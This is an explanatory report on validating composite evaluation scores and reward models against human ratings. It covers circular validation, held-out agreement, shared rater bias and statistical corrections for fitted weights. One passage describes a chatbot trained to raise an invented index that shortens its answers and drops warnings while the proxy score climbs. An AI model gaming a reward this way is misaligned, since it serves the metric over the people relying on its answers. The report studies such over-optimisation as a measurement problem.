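# Validating composite evaluation scores and reward models against the human ratings used to build them

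## What these scores are and how checking them becomes circular

A composite score combines several simpler measures, called components, into one number, usually as a weighted sum. Developers use composite scores to rank chatbots, coding agents and image generators because asking people to judge every output costs too much. A reward model is fitted to human judgments and can score any output, and developers use its scores to train or steer another model. Composite scores and reward models are both proxies for the quality that people care about.

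Developers who publish a proxy have to show that it tracks the quality it stands in for, and they usually do this by showing that it agrees with human ratings. A human rating is a person's score for an output, or a choice between two outputs. But developers often use human ratings to build the proxy too. A developer picks the weights that make a score agree with a set of ratings, then cites that agreement as proof that the score works. This is circular because picking weights this way would produce some agreement even if the score's components had nothing to do with quality.

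### A composite score built from 60 answers

Suppose a company wants an index of how good its chatbot's answers are. It measures three components of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1: accuracy (the share of factual statements that match a reference text), clarity (a readability formula) and brevity (a value that falls as the answer gets longer). It then pays people to rate 60 answers and tries many sets of weights until the weighted sum lines up with the ratings as closely as possible. Say the search ends at 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity. An answer with accuracy 0.9, clarity 0.8 and brevity 0.3 then gets

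$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

The general form is $S = \sum_k w_k q_k$, where each component $q_k$ is between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_k$ are never negative and sum to 1. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses this formula and calls it compensatory, because a high component can offset a low one. In the invented index, an answer with an accuracy of only 0.6 also reaches 0.75 if its clarity and brevity are both 0.9. The paper therefore recommends printing the components beside the total and adding hard minimums that high scores elsewhere cannot offset.

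A score's weights don't have to come from human ratings. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1 because its designers judged those proportions right. They recomputed the ranking under two other weightings, and the top four models and the last one kept their places. Weights set this way may be poor, but since no ratings shaped the score, agreement with human ratings would be new evidence in its favour.

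### Reward models

In the chatbot index, people chose the components and the ratings only set three weights, whereas in a reward model the ratings also shape the features that the score depends on. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, annotators rank different outputs of a language model. Second, the developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they fit a reward model that can score any output, including ones nobody has ranked. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that it produces higher-scoring outputs more often.

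A reward model can also guide a policy's output without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, one of the uses *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists, the policy generates N answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows how close the two kinds of proxy are. Its researchers wanted to score plans by which an AI agent could repair damage it had done on a computer, and they had a rubric for good plans. One scorer was a language model prompted with the rubric. The other was a reward model fitted to the choices people made between pairs of plans, using the same rubric. Nobody specified how much each criterion should count. Fitting the reward model determined this implicitly from people's choices.

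Nobody can read off from a trained reward model how much weight it gives each quality. Researchers have to probe the model to find out what it has learned, and they sometimes find biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found an 89.5 percent preference for structured responses. Across all the biases tested, the models went against the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations.

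### Measuring agreement

Three correlation coefficients are in common use, and each runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how close the points come to a straight line in a plot of the score against the ratings. Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of raw values, so it measures only how consistently a higher score goes with a higher rating. *CuRe* (2025) explains this as how well a monotonic function describes the relationship. Kendall's is the share of output pairs that the score and the raters order the same way, minus the share that they order oppositely.

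Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the higher score goes to the output that people preferred. Guessing gives 0.5. When there are no ties, Kendall's coefficient over the same pairs is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.75 is a Kendall correlation of only 0.5. Accuracy varies a good deal by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary reward model with a public one on pairs with a clear human winner. The proprietary model picked that winner in 73.9 percent of 195 coding pairs and 87.5 percent of 120 mathematics pairs, compared with 57.3 and 70.8 percent for the public model.

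Even a perfect correlation does not show that scores are accurate, because an index that was 20 points too high for every answer would still have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the true values. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which correlates automatic scores for generated interface images with experts' scores, warns that its correlations do not establish that the automatic scores are right in absolute terms or that the experts agreed with one another.

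### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have been checking tests against human opinion for about a century, and AI researchers borrow their vocabulary. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if people repeated the ratings. The textbook chapter *Validity* quotes the American testing standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A score can therefore be valid for one use and invalid for another.

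Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with or predicts a separate standard, called the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the familiar study, in which the investigator gives the test, "obtains an independent criterion measure on the same subjects" and computes a correlation. The company has no independent criterion if it tests its index on the 60 ratings that set the weights.

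Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl hold that it needs investigating whenever no available criterion fully defines that quality, which is surely the case for "helpfulness". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity. Authors use these terms differently. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies agreement with human judgment under construct validity and reserves "criterion validity" for predicting an outcome such as a sale. Under the definitions above, agreement with ratings is criterion validity with the ratings as the criterion, and whether the ratings are a suitable criterion is a separate question.

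### Three ways the check becomes circular

The company now announces that its index correlates at 0.70 with human ratings. Suppose it computed that figure on the same 60 answers it used to set the weights. Each rating depends partly on the answer and partly on chance, such as whether the rater was tired or lenient. The weights are fitted to both, so some of the measured agreement comes from matching chance. This correlation, called fitting-set agreement, is therefore higher than the agreement to expect on new answers. The inflation is slight for an index with three weights and severe for a model with as many adjustable parameters as ratings.

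Neuroscientists call this error double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, treat weighting as a continuous form of data selection. In one example, they used all their brain-scan data to pick out responsive points in one region, and only then split the data into training and test halves. The activity at those points apparently let them tell, more than 90 percent of the time, which task a person was doing and which type of object the person was looking at. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, because the points had been selected using both halves of the data. When they made the selection independent of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data, but was still about 75 percent for the object type. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals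 published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this sort, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

*IWR-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can rebuild an interactive web page from a video, closely resembles the invented index. Its designers had five PhD-level students rate 60 outputs, then tried functionality weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A weight of 0.7 gave the best correlation with overall quality, 0.65, and the paper presents this as "empirically validating" the heavier weight. This is a sensible way to choose a weight, but one of the weights had to rank first, and 0.65 is the highest of nine correlations computed on the same ratings used to choose it. The solution is to measure held-out agreement, using ratings that played no part in building the score. When ratings are scarce, cross-fitting serves much the same purpose.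 It divides the ratings into parts and scores each part with weights fitted only on the others.

Suppose the company does collect 60 new ratings from the same pool of people, and the correlation barely drops. Suppose also that none of these people had time to check facts, and that all of them gave higher marks to answers that sounded confident. The new ratings then contain the same error as the old ones, and the index passes because it reproduces that error. Collecting more ratings averages out the errors of individual raters, but it doesn't remove shared rater bias, an error all the raters make.

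Highly reliable ratings can still measure the wrong quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so consistently rates something other than what was intended. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity". In their example, a psychiatrist calls an easy-going patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to treat that verdict as better than the test it is supposed to check.

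Validation can still be circular when AI judges replace the human raters. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), language models supplied the scores used to determine the "correct" preferences. The paper addresses circularity as a possible objection, answering that neither of the two main judges is among the 19 models tested and that humans verified every label. This rules out a main judge scoring its own work, but not preferences that many language models share. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own design, in which the gold reward model (the one standing in for human judgment) and the proxies being tested come from the same model family. Shared preferences could explain part of the measured advantage. To expose shared rater bias, the company needs a different kind of evidence. It could plant factual errors in good answers and check whether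 the index falls (a construct validity test), or record whether customers' problems were solved (an independent outcome).

The remaining fault appears when the company trains its chatbot to raise the index. Brevity is the easiest component to raise, so the answers shrink to a line or two and drop their warnings. The average index climbs from 0.75 to 0.90, and the company reports an improvement. None of the 60 rated answers was nearly this short, so the old correlation does not show whether people would like the new ones. Training selected these answers because they scored well, so their high scores are not evidence that they are good. If training goes far enough, it leads to over-optimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies of reward models that high accuracy on familiar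 data need not carry over to the results of training.

Here the company has to judge the new answers with a measure that was not used in training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for image generators. Its researchers took the training reward from software that reads the text in an image, and used several other automatic evaluators only for testing. They also ran a human comparison, but it was limited to 30 prompts, with one author as the only judge.

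The remedies cover different ground:

| Check | Reused ratings | Shared rater bias | Optimised outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ratings of the original chatbot's answers | Solves it | No help | No help |
| New ratings of the trained chatbot's answers, same pool of raters | Solves it | No help | Solves it |
| Construct validity tests on the original chatbot's answers | Only with new data | Can expose it | No help |
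| Independent outcomes from the trained chatbot's answers | Solves it, if the outcomes did not set the weights | Solves it | Solves it, if training did not target the outcomes |

The conditions in the bottom row matter in practice. Chen and colleagues had verified purchases for 60 sales conversations, and purchases are about as independent of rater opinion as a measure can be. They used those purchases to reweight their quality score, and its correlation with purchases rose from 0.272 to 0.351, but they measured both correlations on the same 60 conversations. They acknowledge that the new weights need testing on other data.

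### Whether ratings are the target or evidence of it

How much shared rater bias matters depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If the target is approval itself, as for a company that only wants answers its customers like, shared bias is not a problem, because there is no further standard by which all the customers could be mistaken. Reuse is still a problem, because 60 ratings are only a sample of approval, and so is optimisation, because customers may dislike what the training produces. If ratings are meant as evidence of something else, such as whether an answer is true or a piece of code works, all three problems arise. Designers who include a component called "accuracy" in an index are using ratings in this second way, even if they say otherwise.

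The philosopher Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators and complains that developers rarely make the choice between them explicit. Annotators may have authority, meaning that a representative group has the right to decide how a system behaves, whether or not a correct answer exists. This is the approval view. They may instead provide evidence about facts, or extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers used annotators in this third way in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they tended to screen out annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. For this report's purposes, extension works like evidence because the annotators can all misread the designers in the same way, but it is easier to check because the designers can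 rate some of the answers themselves.

Coyne also allows for a middle case, in which ratings are evidence of what a community prefers. A taste then counts as an error if the annotators have it but the community as a whole does not, and only a more representative group of raters would reveal it.

The approval view also has a weakness, because a rating may not record approval. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on or make up a preference on the spot. In their analysis of two sets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They grant that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But where the wording of a question or the order of the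 answers pushes every rater the same way, shared rater bias is again a problem, even for someone who cares only about approval.

The evidence view has to explain how a score fitted to fallible ratings could ever be more trustworthy than the ratings. Cronbach and Meehl answer with the example of the thermometer. People first had reason to trust it because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, but today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, the Binet intelligence scale started as a test that agreed with schoolteachers, and psychologists eventually believed it over them. A score can therefore start from ratings and become more trustworthy than they are. To do this, the thermometer needed steady melting points, a nearly straight-line relation to gas pressure and a theory of heat that explained its readings, none of which came from asking more people how hot things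 felt.

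## How weights are fitted to ratings and how much agreement the fitting creates

When developers fit a score to human ratings, some of its agreement with those ratings comes from chance. How much depends mostly on the number of free parameters and the number of ratings, so both are worth counting for each method in use.

### Grid search

The simplest method is to try out a list of candidate weights, as the company did for its chatbot index. The designers of *IWR-Bench* did this twice. They first combined two measures of how a rebuilt web page looks: a low-level one, $L$, which averages text and image similarity to the original, and a high-level one, $H$, which is an AI model's overall judgment. They then combined the result with functionality, $F$, the share of scripted user actions that work on the page:

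$$\text{Visual} = wL + (1-w)H, \qquad \text{Final} = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Visual}.$$

The search for $\alpha$ ended at 0.7, with a correlation of 0.65. For $w$, the designers tried the same nine values against the students' separate ratings of visual fidelity, and the Spearman correlation peaked at 0.57 when $w = 0.5$. The paper reports only these two peaks, so readers can't tell how much higher the correlation was at $\alpha = 0.7$ than at $\alpha = 0.5$.

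GPT-5 ranks first in the benchmark regardless of $\alpha$, because it leads on both functionality and visual fidelity. The choice of $\alpha$ does affect lower ranks. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the latest GPT-4o by 30.4 to 29.6, but at $\alpha = 0.5$, GPT-4o would lead by 37.6 to 36.2.

### Regression

Grid search gets out of hand quickly. Nine values for each of seven weights make almost five million combinations. Regression instead calculates the best-fitting weights directly. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed this for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service that looks up train times. They believed they were the first to suggest using user satisfaction to set the weights. Their formula is

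$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success, which is how often the system and the user ended up with the right details (such as departure city and time of day), corrected for matches expected by chance. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, putting all measures on one scale so that their weights are comparable. Users fill in a satisfaction survey after each dialogue, and multiple linear regression finds the weights that best predict their answers.

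Walker and colleagues worked through an invented data set of 16 users, eight for each of two systems. They regressed satisfaction on the number of utterances, the number of repairs and $\kappa$. Only $\kappa$ and repairs were statistically significant, so they dropped the number of utterances and ran the regression again. The result, $0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$, accounted for 92 percent of the variance in satisfaction. They call satisfaction "the external validation criterion", although they fitted the weights to it. They also say that developers no longer need to collect satisfaction ratings once they have the weights. However, they warn against applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks, and recommend repeating the regression across many of them to see which factors generalise.

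Fits to real dialogues were looser. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) describes a fit for ELVIS, a system for reading email by phone. A stepwise regression, which adds and removes candidate measures according to how much they improve the fit, selected four measures that together accounted for 39 percent of the variance in satisfaction. The published test statistic implies 197 dialogues. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that speech recognition quality, task success and elapsed time accounted for 55 percent of the variance for another system, TOOT.

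A smaller experiment in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* shows how much fitted weights depend on the sample. Only the number of user turns and the speech recognition score predicted satisfaction. Task success dropped out because people completed the task in 33 of 36 cases, so the regression had hardly any failures to fit. If a developer kept those weights and then broke the system, the score would hardly change, even though users clearly care whether they get their email.

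Researchers tested PARADISE functions on dialogues they had left out of the fitting. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) found that the fitted models generalised well across two systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports more mixed results from tests in which researchers fitted the regression on 90 percent of the data and evaluated it on the other 10 percent, or fitted it on one system and evaluated it on another. Predictions were much better for TOOT than for a system called ANNIE, and a model fitted to novices' dialogues could not predict the scores that experienced ANNIE users gave.

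### Partial least squares

Ordinary regression fails when there are as many components as ratings, because it can then match any set of ratings exactly. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds composite scores from fewer than 100 ratings and many candidate components, so it uses partial least squares (PLS), which works better in this situation.

Their procedure starts with a language model, which writes 17 candidate components for the task. Most are single criteria or longer rubrics that another language model then applies as a judge. The researchers add a library of 48 published measures and use a search step to narrow everything down to about 30 candidates. They standardise the candidates' scores into a matrix $X$, with one row per output and one column per candidate, and put the human ratings in a vector $y$. PLS with a single component then looks for the weights, constrained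 to have total length 1, whose weighted sum varies most closely with the ratings:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2.$$

The solution $w^*$ is proportional to $X^\top y$. Since the columns are standardised, each candidate's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. Ordinary regression also accounts for overlap between candidates, which makes it unstable when two are near-duplicates. It may give them huge weights of opposite sign, whereas PLS gives both a moderate weight. PLS then forms the combined score $t = Xw^*$ and predicts the ratings as $\hat y = \beta t$, where $\beta = t^\top y / t^\top t$.

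Ryan and colleagues fit the weights twice, first on all the candidates and then on only the top five by size of weight. They then drop any component written by the language model that has a negative weight, since it was supposed to measure something good. They keep published measures with negative weights, because a measure such as length can sensibly count against an answer.

Ryan and colleagues report agreement on held-out data, which makes their results more useful than most. The table shows this agreement as Kendall correlations. "Plain judge" means a language model given only the instructions written for the human raters. MetaMetrics is an earlier method that Ryan and colleagues refitted to the same ratings using boosted decision trees, which can fit data far more flexibly than a weighted sum.

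| Task | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | MetaMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences (SimpEval) | 0.321 | 0.272 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.127 |
| Chatbot helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.204 |
| Product descriptions (EvalGen) | 0.334 | 0.161 | 0.382 | 0.272 | −0.214 |
| Code suggestions (RealHumanEval) | 0.160 | 0.069 | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
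| Travel plans (CoGym) | −0.034 | 0.199 | 0.365 | 0.276 | −0.119 |

Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics beats every alternative on all five tasks holds with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, but not with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, the fitted score has no visible relation to people's ratings of travel plans, and the plain judge does better. On chatbot helpfulness, the best published measure also scores slightly higher than AutoMetrics, at 0.327 to 0.324.

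Travel plans had the smallest fitting set, with 37 ratings, followed by product descriptions with 57. These are also the two tasks on which MetaMetrics correlated negatively with the held-out ratings. A method with that much freedom and so few ratings can do worse than chance on new outputs, and researchers could not detect this from the fitting set. However, the held-out figures for travel plans are also uncertain. The whole data set has 72 plans, so at most 35 were left for checking, and a Kendall correlation computed on 35 pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.12.

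In a separate experiment, Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings from 5 to 640. Agreement on the test set levelled off at about 80 ratings. With 10 or 20 ratings of code suggestions, leaving out the published measures gave better results than including them. Ryan and colleagues' explanation is that with many weak predictors and few data points, some predictors will match the ratings by luck. Their software therefore uses only the newly written components when a user supplies fewer than 80 ratings.

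### The Bradley-Terry loss

Raters who choose between two outputs supply no number to regress on. Reward model developers usually handle this with a model of paired choices that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

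If $A$ scores 1.2 and $B$ scores 0.4, the model puts the chance that a person picks $A$ at 0.69. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average surprise at the choices people actually made. For $n$ pairs with prompt $x_i$, chosen output $y_i^+$ and rejected output $y_i^-$, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

The example pair adds 0.37 to the sum if the person picked $A$ and 1.17 if they picked $B$. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the sum, and a raw reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

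If $r$ is a weighted sum of fixed components, minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' components. The result is a composite score fitted to choices between outputs instead of numerical ratings. A reward model replaces the sum with a neural network, and fitting it may involve adjusting billions of parameters.

With that many parameters, developers learn almost nothing from agreement on the fitting set. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain why geometrically. A line in a plane can always separate two points, and a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points into any two groups, even when the points all come from the same distribution. Thomas Cover proved a sharper result in 1965. For the linear Bradley-Terry model, it implies that with twice as many pairs as weights, some set of weights will still fit coin-flip choices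 perfectly half the time. Reward model developers generally know this and report accuracy on held-out pairs, but people who tune a seven-part index on 60 answers are less likely to think they have the same problem.

### Benchmarks tuned to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the Bradley-Terry model to rank the chatbots from these votes, estimating one strength for each chatbot instead of scoring each answer. Collecting votes for a new model takes weeks, so developers have built automatic benchmarks and used their correlation with the Arena ranking to show that they are good substitutes. One of these, AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare answers to 805 instructions. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues added a correction for that model's bias toward long answers and reported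 that the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Although the Arena has collected millions of votes, a benchmark's correlation with its ranking has only one data point per model, and usually only a few dozen models appear on both lists. With 30 models, the usual 95 percent interval is 0.88 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.94, and 0.96 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.98. (Comparing two versions of a benchmark on the same models is more precise than those intervals suggest, because both versions share much of the same chance error.) A developer who tries several judges, length penalties and mixes of questions, and keeps the combination with the highest Arena correlation, is fitting weights to 30 ratings.

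High correlations are also easy to get when the list runs from small old models to large new ones, because the gaps in ability are so wide that almost any sensible test will put the models in roughly the right order. Ordering the top ten models is harder, and a high correlation over the whole list is little evidence that a test can do it.

### How much agreement comes from nothing

Suppose ordinary regression is used to fit the weights of $p$ components to $n$ ratings, and the components have nothing to do with quality. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the ratings that the fitted score accounts for, and its square root is the correlation between the score and the ratings.

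Once the mean is subtracted, the list of ratings is an arrow in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The weighted sums that regression can choose from fill a flat slice of that space with $p$ dimensions. $R^2$ is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies inside the slice. If the ratings are unrelated to the components, the arrow points in a random direction as far as the slice is concerned, so each of the $n-1$ dimensions gets an equal share on average. Hence

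$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

With seven useless components and 60 ratings, the expected $R^2$ is 7/59, or 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. The correlation would exceed 0.48 in one case in twenty. If the weights can't be negative, about half of the useless components get a weight of zero because they correlate with the ratings in the wrong direction. The expected $R^2$ then falls to around 0.06, a correlation of about 0.24.

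The next table gives the correlation, $\sqrt{p/(n-1)}$, that useless components produce when the weights are free.

| Useless components | 30 ratings | 60 ratings | 200 ratings | 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

These sample sizes count independent ratings. The 60 pages in IWR-Bench are three models' attempts at the same 20 tasks, so if some tasks are easy for all three models, the pages carry less information than 60 unrelated pages would. Having five raters score the same page improves that page's rating but doesn't increase the number of pages.

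Most components are not useless, of course. If the best possible weights would give a squared correlation of $\rho^2$ across all outputs, chance can only work on the part those weights leave unexplained:

$$E[R^2] \approx \rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

Solving this for $\rho^2$ gives the textbook correction known as adjusted $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

If an index with five components is fitted to 80 ratings and has an $R^2$ of 0.30, its developers would report a correlation of 0.55. The adjusted $R^2$ is $1 - 0.70 \times 79/74 = 0.253$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50.

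But 0.50 is an estimate for the best possible weights, and the developers don't have those. They have the weights that suited 80 particular ratings, which will do a bit worse on new outputs. A formula that the statistician Michael Browne published in 1975 estimates this second loss:

$$\rho_c^2 = \frac{(n-p-3)\,\rho^4 + \rho^2}{(n-2p-2)\,\rho^2 + p}.$$

Substituting 0.253 for $\rho^2$ gives 0.219, so the developers should expect a correlation of about 0.47 on fresh data from the same source. The increase from 0.47 to 0.55 due to fitting is modest, but it would make their index look better than a rival that truly correlates at 0.50.

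It's easy to misuse this formula by entering the raw $R^2$ where an estimate of $\rho^2$ belongs. David Walker (2007) did this in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, where he compared Browne's formula with three others and a resampling method on nine textbook data sets and declared Browne's the most accurate on eight. In the example above, using the raw $R^2$ gives a correlation of 0.52 on fresh data, which can't be right because it exceeds the 0.50 estimated for the best possible weights. On Walker's data set of 20 people with two predictors and an $R^2$ of 0.255, his version gives 0.221, although adjusted $R^2$ is only 0.167.

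The error went unnoticed because David Walker measured each formula's bias as the gap between its estimate and the original $R^2$, and treated a smaller gap as better. The original $R^2$ is the inflated number these formulas are meant to correct, so the formula that corrected least looked most accurate. The other three formulas he lists use the raw $R^2$ by design. For the five-component index, they give correlations of 0.44 to 0.45, slightly lower than the 0.47 from Browne's formula.

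The corrections are tiny when there are many ratings. For ELVIS, with four measures and 197 dialogues, adjusted $R^2$ is 0.377, compared with the published $R^2$ of 0.39. They are also small when the true agreement is very high, because little unexplained variance is left for the weights to fit by chance. An Arena-matched benchmark with five free weights, 30 models and an $R^2$ of 0.90 would have an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.88, so the correlation would drop from 0.95 to 0.94. However, the correlations of rival benchmarks often differ by no more than that.

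### Why tuning one weight adds little

By the same reasoning, IWR-Bench's search over nine values of $\alpha$ would create little agreement by chance, because neighboring values give similar scores. The score at 0.7, for example, is nearly the same as the score at 0.6. If functionality and visual fidelity were both useless and unrelated to each other, the best of the nine weightings would correlate with 60 ratings at only about 0.07 on average, compared with about 0.19 for the best of nine unrelated useless scores.

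The effect is even smaller when the score and the ratings really agree. Fitting a single free weight adds about $(1-R^2)/(n-1)$ to the squared correlation, which for a correlation of 0.65 and 60 pages is 0.58/59, or 0.01. On new pages, the squared correlation with the fitted weight is also lower than with the ideal weight by about the same amount. Subtracting both amounts from the squared correlation reduces the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.63. Even if the 60 pages held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the correlation would be about 0.60.

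So the correlation of 0.65 is decent evidence that the benchmark's final score agrees moderately with these five students, provided nothing else about the score was tuned to them. It's much weaker evidence that functionality should be weighted at 0.7. Nearby weights produce almost the same scores and correlations, so the correlation could easily have peaked at 0.5 or 0.8 on a different set of 60 pages.

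### Choices that the formulas leave out

In the formulas, $p$ should count everything developers used the ratings to decide, although they naturally count only the components in the final score. For example, in PARADISE's second regression, Walker and colleagues started with three measures and dropped one because it failed a significance test on the same 16 users. Their final function had two measures, but they had used the data to select them from three.

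AutoMetrics illustrates how much selecting components can inflate agreement. Suppose 30 candidates are all useless and unrelated to one another, and a developer with 37 ratings keeps the five that correlate best and refits. If the five had been fixed in advance, PLS would produce a correlation of about 0.35 by chance. Choosing the best five of 30 raises that to about 0.57, by a rough calculation. The real figure is lower because Ryan and colleagues' candidates overlap heavily, and they test on held-out ratings instead of relying on the fitted correlation. They also compared their design options only on a development set, without using the test set. On that development set, the five-component score for travel plans did slightly worse than the single best component, 0.329 against 0.356.

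Other choices do not appear in the final formula. Many components are now language model judges, and a developer may rewrite a judge's prompt a dozen times until its scores look close to the human ratings. If a developer tried twenty judges on 60 ratings, and their scores were unrelated to the ratings and to each other, the best correlation would be about 0.24. The published score would contain only the best judge, with no fitted weight. Rewrites of a prompt usually produce related scores, so the true inflation is smaller, but readers cannot estimate it unless the developer reports how many prompts were tried. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists removing outliers among the common forms of circular analysis, and an example would be discarding a rater who seems careless because his ratings disagree with the index.

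Developers can also choose the shape of the formula. IWR-Bench reports an alternative in which the weights depended on the share of actions that succeeded, which was rejected because it separated the models poorly. That decision wasn't based on the ratings, so it shouldn't have inflated the 0.65 correlation with them. A developer who rejected the alternative because it lowered the correlation would have been using the ratings again to fit the score.

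*Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*, published by Edward Cureton in 1950, demonstrated this to psychologists with random data. For each of 29 students whose grades he had, Cureton threw 85 numbered tags on a table and recorded which ones landed with the number up, as if each tag were a test question that the student had got right or wrong. He then kept 24 items that went with good or bad grades, as test developers of the time did with real questions. Scores on this 24-item test correlated at 0.82 with the students' grades.

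Chance and selection are enough to explain the result. With 29 students, the correlation between one tag and the grades will typically be about 0.19 in either direction by chance. Choosing 24 of the 85 tags picks out those with larger correlations. When they are added together, their chance agreement with the grades builds up, while the rest of their randomness partly cancels out. A rough calculation puts the total's correlation with the grades at about 0.8. Cureton called any validity coefficient computed from the data used to select the items "baloney". He rejected the common advice to interpret such coefficients "with caution", since there was nothing in them to interpret.

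Selecting and testing on the same data can inflate results even when the selected components measure something real. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' random-number experiment, selection on all the data produced over 90 percent accuracy from noise, but they also simulated a case with a real signal. They created an artificial brain scan with 18,000 points, of which 100 were active, equally so in conditions A and B, and inactive in conditions C and D. They located the active region by looking for points that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of points tested. The method found the right region. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. There was no true difference, but the test gave false positives 20 times in 100 instead of the expected 5.

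The points at the edge of the region caused the error. Some were included because noise had raised their response to A, and the same noise then inflated A's result in the comparison with B. Similarly, the components of a composite score can all measure quality, but if they were chosen because they agreed with one batch of ratings, comparisons made on that batch will still be biased towards whatever the selection favoured. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and suggest that it persists partly because journals favour beautiful results.

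### Giving every component the same weight

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that fitting weights is often not worth the trouble. In studies that predicted an outcome from several measures, he compared regression weights with equal weights on standardised measures. Predictions made with regression weights had a correlation of 0.54 with later faculty ratings of graduate students on the data used to fit the weights, and 0.38 on new data. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. On this view, a developer only needs to know which measures matter and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

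Equal weights do well because most sensible weightings produce nearly the same score. The invented chatbot index weights accuracy, clarity and brevity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the three components vary by equal amounts, an equally weighted version would correlate with the index at 0.94 when the components are unrelated, and at 0.98 when each pair correlates at 0.5. The right weights can therefore improve the score only slightly, while fitting them from a small sample adds error.

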